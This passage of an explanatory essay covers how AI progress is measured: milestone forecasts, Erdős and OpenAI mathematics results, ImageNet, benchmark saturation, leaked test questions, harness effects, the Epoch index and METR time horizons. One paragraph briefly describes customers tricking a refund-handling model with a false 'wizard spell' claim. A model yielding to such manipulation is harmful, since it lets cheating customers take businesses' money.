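Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, and about 0.27 if 1.5 times later, so they got the overall pace about right. The score is weaker evidence about whether they knew which milestones would come first, because someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would be met could have said 31 percent for each and scored 0.215. Levermore's method slightly understates the researchers' accuracy, because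 he rounded their probabilities down. When he shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so they did know something about the order.

### Why the scoring is disputed

Levermore gives his count of ten a 90 percent range of 7 to 15, which is wide for a list meant to be specific. Part of the problem is that the 2016 survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't check that. A second survey, in 2019, asked instead when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", and its results are in Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*.

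They counted only two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by the start of 2022. These were poker and outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games. They credit the Atari milestone to DeepMind's program Agent57 in March 2020. Three years after Agent57, Levermore marked that milestone as unmet. Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games, but there are many more Atari games than that.

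Even the forecast for Atari is uncertain, because it depends on how the 2016 answers are pooled. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities and got an even chance by 2025. Zhang and colleagues used a method that is less sensitive to extreme answers and got 2033. Agent57 was therefore five years early by the first forecast and 13 years early by the second. Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a song good enough for the American top 40 typically said in ten years, but those asked for the probability within ten years typically said 27.5 percent.

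A milestone can also stay unmet because nobody tries to meet it. The researchers expected AI to win at Angry Birds sooner than anything else on the list, but no program had beaten the best human players by 2022. Zhang and colleagues suggest that no large laboratory had made the effort, though the organisers of the Angry Birds contest thought deep learning was badly suited to the game. Other milestones may be met without anyone knowing. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues thought language models might already be able to write a good history essay or read aloud like an actor, but they knew of nobody who had tested recent models on those tasks.

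Some of the 22 milestones that Levermore marked as unmet may since have been met. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, by 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human entrant scored 90. If that result counts, AI reached the milestone about 25 years earlier than forecast.

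In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, collected published test results from blog posts, review articles and research papers into one public document, and invited researchers to add to it. The group mainly wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon need legal and political attention. A record like this avoids the errors of forecasting, but it covers only abilities that somebody has already found a way to score. The EFF acknowledged that many problems were still so hard that no good tests for them existed.

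In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave all but four of 39 milestones at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The milestones included building a payment-processing website from scratch. The survey used the same definition of "feasible" as the 2016 survey, so the answers will be just as hard to score.

### What an early milestone tells us

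People usually watch milestones to learn about something bigger. But the researchers in the 2019 survey didn't assume that if AI won a mathematics competition 25 years early, human-level AI would be 25 years closer too. Zhang and colleagues tested whether 266 people's dates for human-level AI predicted the same people's 782 milestone forecasts, and found no correlation. If the two were unrelated, chance alone would produce a link at least as strong about 70 percent of the time by one method and 79 percent by another ($p$ = 0.695 and 0.785).

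In the first method, someone who expected human-level AI to take twice as long expected a milestone to take about 5 percent longer, but the data are compatible with anything from 16 percent shorter to 31 percent longer. There might be a modest link that the survey was too small or too noisy to detect.

From 2016 to 2019, forecasts moved closer for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys. The forecast for a *New York Times* bestseller moved 25 years closer, and the one for the Putnam 29 years closer. The forecast for human-level AI moved later, from 2058 to 2060, although the definition had changed slightly.

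This matters because a milestone can settle an argument only if the two sides expected different things. Suppose some people think human-level AI will come soon and others think it will take a long time, and let $M$ be the event that a certain milestone is met by a certain date. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{soon}\mid M)}{P(\text{late}\mid M)}=\frac{P(M\mid\text{soon})}{P(M\mid\text{late})}\times\frac{P(\text{soon})}{P(\text{late})}.$$

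If both sides gave $M$ the same probability, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the milestone should not change anyone's mind about human-level AI, though it can still be good evidence about the task itself. It is therefore useful to ask people who disagree for their forecasts before choosing the milestones, and to keep the milestones on which their forecasts differ.

The survey measured what researchers believed about the connection, and they could have been wrong. Dependability also differs from human-level AI, since a system could be a mature tool for translating contracts and still be unable to do most other jobs.

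### Newman's candidates

Newman proposed about ten milestones of his own. The table covers five of them.

| Milestone | What it requires | How to meet it cheaply | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tickets | Resolve a stated share of the requests on open-source projects, with changes the maintainers accept | Fix spelling mistakes and other trivial requests | Maintainers accept some AI-written changes, but there is no agreed count of the share |
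| Putnam score | Match the best human entrants | Train on old papers, or make many attempts and submit the best | Met, on DeepSeek's figures |
| New theorems | Produce several results worth publishing in competitive journals, in different fields, with a general-purpose system | Rediscover a forgotten paper, or get published because an AI wrote it | Companies claim hundreds, and experts have checked few |
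| A good novel | Write a book with ordinary literary merits and no human editing | Sell it as a curiosity | No agreed judge, so no agreed answer |
| Housework | Do the laundry, clean or cook in several homes that the robot's makers have never seen | Pick easy homes, or have a person steer the robot remotely | Demonstrations of short chores, but no agreed trial |

The tickets have a flaw that Newman could not fix. Once AI can handle a kind of request, somebody will use it to clear all of those requests, leaving open only the ones it can't handle. The share of open tickets that AI can resolve will therefore always be near zero, however good it gets. Newman calls such milestones *self-polluting*. A colleague suggested counting the closed tickets that AI had resolved without help. That would work, but it would measure all the AI tools in use together, and only after the fact. Jobs have the same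 flaw, because employers rewrite them around whatever AI can't yet do.

Newman decided that only the Putnam and the laundry met all his criteria. The Putnam is a strange choice because it is a proxy task, like the bar exam. It has 12 self-contained problems with known solutions, and few people care about the score except as a sign of mathematical talent. Laundry is a better choice because the task existed long before robots did, anyone can see whether the clothes are clean, and it is hard to tailor a stranger's house to the machine. The milestone still needs to specify numbers, such as how many houses and how many failures.

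Another of Newman's candidate milestones comes closer to maturity than anything in the table. It is met when businesses let a language model decide on refunds while talking to customers, with no more oversight than human staff get. Newman chose it because models were easy to trick. A customer could claim to be a wizard whose spell compelled the model to pay, and the model might accept the claim. A business that hands over these decisions risks its own money on the model being dependable when some customers are trying to cheat it. Businesses could meet the milestone easily by capping refunds at a few dollars, so the wording should include an amount.

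### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics resemble the Channel in that mathematicians often know exactly what they would like to prove long before anyone can prove it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of such problems. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced a test made from 68 of them that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the 68. Each is stated precisely in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

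Epoch AI (2026) gives a model one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* adds that the models get no human guidance and work inside a fixed, published harness, the software that supplies their tools. In the September 2026 run, AI solved two of the 68 problems. By late October, people had solved 17, with or without AI. They worked under many different conditions, so the two counts can't be compared directly.

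Two out of 68 understates what AI can do in mathematics, because AI had already solved some of Erdős's other problems before August and those were not eligible. Epoch AI limits this further example of self-pollution by keeping the same 68 problems, so the test will not get harder as people solve them.

An earlier episode shows why the rules matter. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. GPT-5 had in fact found old papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom explained that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Searching the literature well is useful, but it is a degenerate way to meet the theorem milestone. All the solutions to the 68 problems appeared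 after the latest published training cutoff of any tested model. A model can still solve a problem by recombining known methods, as plenty of good human mathematics does, and Epoch AI says that it can be hard to judge how new such a solution is.

The Erdős test resembles the Channel flight quite closely. The obstacle is older than the machines, the conditions are public, and a computer can confirm the result. It does not show whether a model can choose a problem worth solving or explain the answer so that others can use it. It also does not measure how often a model would present a false proof as correct if Lean were not used to check it.

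OpenAI's results are on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The 2016 survey expected AI to routinely and autonomously prove theorems that top journals would publish around 2059. If OpenAI's results are correct, they come close to that milestone, which also required the AI to think of the theorems itself. Some mathematicians suspect that the model did, because the questions were so specialised, but OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked.

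Checking has been slow. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 are about 2 percent of the total, but this is not an error rate, because experts had read very few of the papers by then. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in number theory, his field, and found seven of them relevant. Only one had a formal check in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

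By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he worries about serious errors in the rest. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell how hard the solved ones were or how often the model succeeds.

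A Lean proof may also fail to verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof were relying on an argument that no computer had checked. In late October OpenAI claimed a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it.

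Some of the papers may be correct but of little use for now. One mathematician could not follow the solution to a favourite problem of his, and said that as a journal editor he would have rejected it, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Others were delighted, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics.

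The manuscripts are like the Channel flight in that many of the problems had defeated people for years. They differ in who ran the attempt and in what we know about the failures. OpenAI has not published its model's failures, whereas everyone knew that Latham had ended up in the sea. After the crossing, other people could buy Blériot's aeroplane and fly it. Nobody outside OpenAI can use this model yet, so we can't tell from the manuscripts whether it works without its makers.

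### Porting half a million lines of code

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to port 535,496 lines of Bun in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Porting meant rewriting the code in another programming language while keeping the program's behaviour the same. Sumner created Bun, which many software developers rely on to run JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser.

Porting Bun is much closer to real work than solving a competition problem. Bun wasn't built as a benchmark, and its users will notice if the new version breaks. The port was also too fast for a person to have done the hard parts, which is a common objection to AI coding. It averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day. If the new code was about as long as the old, an engineer reading ten hours a day would have had to read 81 lines a minute to see all of it. Nobody can review code properly at that speed, so most of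 the confidence in the result has to come from automated tests.

Ports suit AI unusually well because the old program completely specifies what the new one should do. If the right behaviour is unclear, a person or a program can run the old version and compare. Most software projects instead begin with a vague request from a customer who may change their mind. Newman wanted to exclude programming tasks that are long only because they contain many unrelated details, such as correcting every spelling mistake in a huge program. A port is harder than that because the translated pieces have to work together, but it can still be divided into many small jobs with clear answers.

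As a milestone, the port is more like the Army's contract with the Wrights than the Channel flight. Both had a detailed specification, and both had to produce something useful. But the Army wrote its own terms and made the Wrights train other pilots, whereas Bun's creator was in charge of the port, and he knew better than almost anyone where it was likely to go wrong. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells AI for writing code. The port doesn't show whether an engineer who had never seen Bun could have supervised it, or whether people can maintain half a million lines of code that nobody has read closely.

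A follow-up milestone could test both. For a fixed price, an outside team would port a large program it didn't write. A year later, someone would compare the serious faults users had reported in the new version with those reported in the old version during its last year.

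## Following progress with fixed tests

A milestone like a ported program can take a year to judge, whereas a benchmark scores each new system as soon as somebody runs the test. But the tasks are chosen in advance, so developers can build systems that are good at those tasks in particular.

### How ImageNet worked

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly contest for programs that label photographs. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they gathered photographs from Flickr and search engines and hired online workers to check which of 1,000 categories each one showed. Entrants got about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training and 100,000 unlabelled ones for the test. The organisers marked entries on their own server and kept the test answers secret, so nobody could fit a program to those answers.

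Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed a strawberry next to an apple. To avoid punishing a program for naming the apple, the rules allowed five guesses. The *top-5 error* is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of photographs, and $d_{ij}$ is 0 if guess $j$ for photograph $i$ matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5 percent.

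| Year | Winner's top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| 2015 (ResNet) | 3.6% |
| 2017 (SENet) | 2.3% |

The 15.3 percent error often quoted for AlexNet comes from a version trained on extra photographs. The runner-up in 2012 used older methods and had an error of 26.2 percent. With 100,000 test photographs, the margin of error on AlexNet's score was less than half a point, so luck could not explain a ten-point lead. The next year, 24 teams entered, compared with 21 in the contest's first three years combined, and most used deep networks.

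*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) argues that a large collection of labelled photographs would not have done this without the contest. Every team trained on the same photographs and took the same hidden test, so anyone could see which method was better. The contest dropped its labelling event after 2017, when there was little left to improve.

### Beating a person at ImageNet

The usual figure for human error on ImageNet, 5.1 percent, comes from one person, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test at about one a minute. A second annotator, who practised on only 100, had an error rate of 12.0 percent. Nearly half of those mistakes happened because the annotator didn't think of the right category. The five untrained people whom AI Impacts tested had a median error rate of 19 percent. Programs matched the second annotator in 2013, after they had already passed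 the untrained people.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94 percent and claimed the first published result to beat the human figure. But the human annotator had labeled only 1,500 photographs, so their true error rate could have been anywhere from about 4.0 to 6.2 percent, and 4.94 percent was closer to a tie. ResNet's 3.6 percent, later that year, was clearly better than that annotator's rate.

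The program and the annotator also made different mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues found that 37 percent of the first annotator's errors involved telling similar things apart, such as the test's 120 or so breeds of dog, and 24 percent came from forgetting that a category existed. These errors matter less outside the test, since few people need to name 120 breeds. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had more trouble with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and with photographs altered by a colour filter. The annotator never missed an object because it was small. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

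The labels were much less accurate than the organisers thought. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that 0.3 percent were wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled another part of the collection, the 2012 validation set, and found about 12 percent wrong. A third of the photographs had several valid labels. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, a similar American species, which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

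If the hidden test has as many wrong labels, the 2017 winner must have included the wrong label among its guesses for about one photograph in ten. Some of these cases are harmless, because a program with five guesses can name both snakes. But programs also seem to have learned the labellers' habits. When Volkov and colleagues scored single guesses against their new labels, programs trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2 points, while general-purpose models that handle both text and images gained five or six, which means the old labels had made the general-purpose models look worse than they were.

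### How quickly tests now saturate

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. ImageNet took about seven years to saturate. Recent tests have taken much less time, despite hard work to make them difficult.

FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a problem can take an expert weeks. Epoch AI published two as samples and tested models on the other 48. The ARC-AGI tests come from ARC Prize, an organisation that looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-2 uses puzzles on coloured grids. In a 2025 contest with 1,455 teams, the best entry solved 24 percent of the private puzzles at 20 cents each. That price rules out the most expensive models, so the contest score doesn't show the best that AI could do at the time.

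ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with a human baseline.

| Model | Date | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | autumn 2025 | 13% | |
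| GPT-5.2 Pro | by January 2026 | 31% | |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | early 2026 | 38% | |
| GPT-5.5 | by July 2026 | | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | summer 2026 | | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% (corrected version) | 62.7% |

The 98 percent figure comes from OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and means that the model missed one problem. In about a year, the best models went from solving very few of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems to solving almost all of them. Harder mathematics remains, since the same model failed on nearly all of Epoch AI's open Erdős problems.

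By November, OpenAI's advertising no longer featured FrontierMath or ARC-AGI. The newsletter writer thezvi lists the tests in the GPT-6.2 launch graphs in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and neither is among them. Their replacements may not last long either. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on a trial version of a new robotics test, and that the test's makers were already adding harder tasks.

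Test designers can choose between a more precise test and one that stays useful for longer. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty separate systems well only near that level. Spreading the same number of questions from easy to very hard keeps the test useful for longer, but each system's score is noisier because only a few questions are near its level.

### The case for tests that saturate

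Researchers at Epoch AI think the worry about saturation is overdone. Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, says on Epoch AI's podcast that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He finds even a test that models pass completely on release day useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He also points out that some tests have lasted. GPQA, a set of hard science questions from late 2023, took about two years to saturate, even though reasoning models arrived during that time. Paid experts had tried out one another's questions for it.

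His colleague Tom Adamczewski is less optimistic. He thinks benchmarks may now explain less of what people want to know about AI, though people will keep using them because they need some way to compare models. Harder tests also cost more to build. Burnham suggests trying a few sample tasks on current models before spending months on the rest.

Another answer is a test with adjustable difficulty. In MirrorCode, which Adamczewski developed, an AI has to rebuild a program without seeing its code. It gets the user instructions and a working copy to experiment with. The programs can range from ten lines to tens of millions. When Adamczewski recorded the podcast, the best systems could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an engineer several weeks. They could not rebuild the hardest ones, which had around 100,000 lines. Models had saturated many of the early tasks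 before he released the test. Like the port of Bun, these tasks come with a complete specification.

Burnham's argument is even stronger for someone interested in maturity. A dependable technology ought to saturate any fair test of its ordinary work, so we should hope to see saturation. But most benchmarks are too small to show how dependable a system is once it saturates them. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, a system with a perfect score on the 43 problems now in FrontierMath Tier 4 could still fail 7 percent of similar problems.

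OpenAI has proposed a measure that needs no questions at all, as thezvi reports in *AI #197*. It is the *perplexity* of the company's base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ words or word fragments that actually come next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

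A perplexity of 10 means the model predicted the text only as well as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely words each time. Perplexity can keep falling long after models have passed every exam, but predicting words resembles a real job even less than taking an exam does.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. It was a standard test of AI coding until OpenAI published an audit in February 2026. The auditors looked at 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole set. They also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

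Each fault makes the other worse. A good programmer who has never seen a faulty task may write a correct solution and still fail, while a model that remembers the original solution will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can therefore come from remembering more solutions.

One way to check whether test questions have leaked is to withhold some from developers and compare scores on the two sets. This matters for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for it and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 50 percent of those it didn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 25 and 55 percent for the next record holder. If OpenAI had trained its models on its 28 problems, they should have scored higher on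 those than on the other 20. But the withheld problems may have been easier, so these scores don't rule out a small advantage from access to the rest.

FrontierMath had faulty questions too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records problems with two questions in January 2026, one of them a mistake in the marking software. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 12 of the original 50 questions and removed seven more, so 19 were faulty even though professional mathematicians had written them.

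The correction means that the jump from 38 to 98 percent compares two slightly different tests, but it can't explain the whole jump. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems on the old version. Even if all 18 stayed in the test and the model had also been right about all 12 corrected problems without getting credit, it would have solved 30 of the remaining problems, or about three-quarters at most. The rest of the rise must come from better models or from running them differently.

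### The software around the model

A score also depends on the harness. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten commercial video games, did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once it passed 175,000 characters.

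OpenAI wrote a harness that kept the model's reasoning and used *compaction*, which means summarising old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent. People can solve the games, but they lose points for wasted moves.

On 3 September, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts.

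| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping the model's memory mattered far more than extra reasoning. With OpenAI's features, the model did better with no reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The best run with those features cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

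News reports soon compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still eight times Sol's score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.2 percent. The company was testing its own product, but its result is consistent with the harness having a large effect on scores.

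ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats every developer's model alike, and that a system with general intelligence should cope without special features. OpenAI replies that customers use the features, so a test should include them. The standard harness is better for comparing models over time, while OpenAI's is closer to what a customer gets. A record of progress has to use one harness throughout or keep a separate column for each, as ARC Prize now does.

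ARC Prize does not think Astra's result shows general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness. Within those limits, the result is impressive. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who finished the level on 96 percent of levels, whereas ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer moves than AI.

### One scale for many tests

If each test lasts only a year or two, following progress for longer means joining several together. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It borrows a method from school exams called *item response theory*, which lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives the formula for the score that a model $m$ should get on a benchmark $b$:

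$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, and $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The slope sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the models' scores, and gives a range of uncertainty for each model. If two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 50 percent on the first and 5 percent on the second, then the second test is about 29 points more difficult. Another model that took only the second test and scored 50 percent would have an ability about 29 points above the first model's. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

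The formula also explains why saturated tests separate models poorly. With a slope of 0.21, Epoch AI's estimate for ARC-AGI, a model needs about 0.2 points of extra ability to go from 50 to 51 percent, but about 3.3 points to go from 98 to 99 percent. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an index score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. That is 16 points more than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, so scores have been rising by about 15 points a year. How much a year's progress raises a model's result on a test depends on the test's slope. A model at 50 percent on a test like ARC-AGI would reach 96 percent after gaining 15 points. A model at 50 percent on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, would reach only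 77 percent after the same gain.

### What the index can't measure

A single score hides how a model's ability varies between kinds of work. Astra leads the index overall, but Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software engineering to Astra's 164. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that no single order of difficulty suits both people and AI, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI. It uses four abilities instead of one. Epoch AI acknowledges that specialised models can score low despite being very good at their speciality, and that developers can raise their models' scores by training for particular tests.

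It is also unclear how much ability a point represents. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* replies that a point isn't like a degree Celsius, because the size of each step depends on the assumptions in the statistical model. A curve other than the logistic one could fit much the same scores but stretch some parts of the scale more than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the index to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. That is reasonable for large changes, but a slight bend in the line could come from the choice of curve.

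The index's main limitation for judging maturity is that no value means "dependable". The scale has no maximum, and its inputs are average scores. A model that always fails the same tenth of its tasks gets the same average score as one that fails a random tenth, but users can learn which tasks not to give the first model, while they have to check everything the second one does.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a model can be less useful than its high score suggests. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a similar combined index, ranked it second in the world in November 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Thezvi agrees that it solves extremely hard problems, but says it often fails to work out what the user wanted and that most of the reactions he saw were negative. In December he still used Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

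## Following progress by the length of task

Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index have no meaning outside the index. METR instead measures models in human working time, which is easier to interpret because most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in an hour. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The human time indicates the task's difficulty, not how long the model takes. When a model with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it typically does so several times faster than a person would.

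### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the one shell script among four files takes a person three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. The longest task takes about 30 hours.

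1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. METR's contractors had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks without usable times, researchers estimated the length.
2. The AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
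3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's horizon.

The curve is logistic:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50 percent horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve resembles the one behind the Epoch index, except that a task's difficulty comes from people's times. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate:

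$$T_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A model can reliably pass some tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

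The human times leave out failed attempts, and people succeeded on only 286 of their 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more. The failures are censored cases, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. Thomas Kwa accepts this in a note for METR (2026), but says people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

### Horizons and doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending that trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, gave a central estimate of mid-2029. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would reach that horizon around 2027.

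METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
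| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, so the trend became steeper even though the models had not changed.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
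| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR reused the old values for the oldest models instead of retesting them. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The figure of 89 days for the pace of AI progress depends on which tasks are used, since the older tasks gave 109 days.

These horizons and doubling times all predate a correction METR made on 3 March 2026. Its fitting program had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. According to METR (2026), removing the penalty cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and generally raised the 80 percent horizons.

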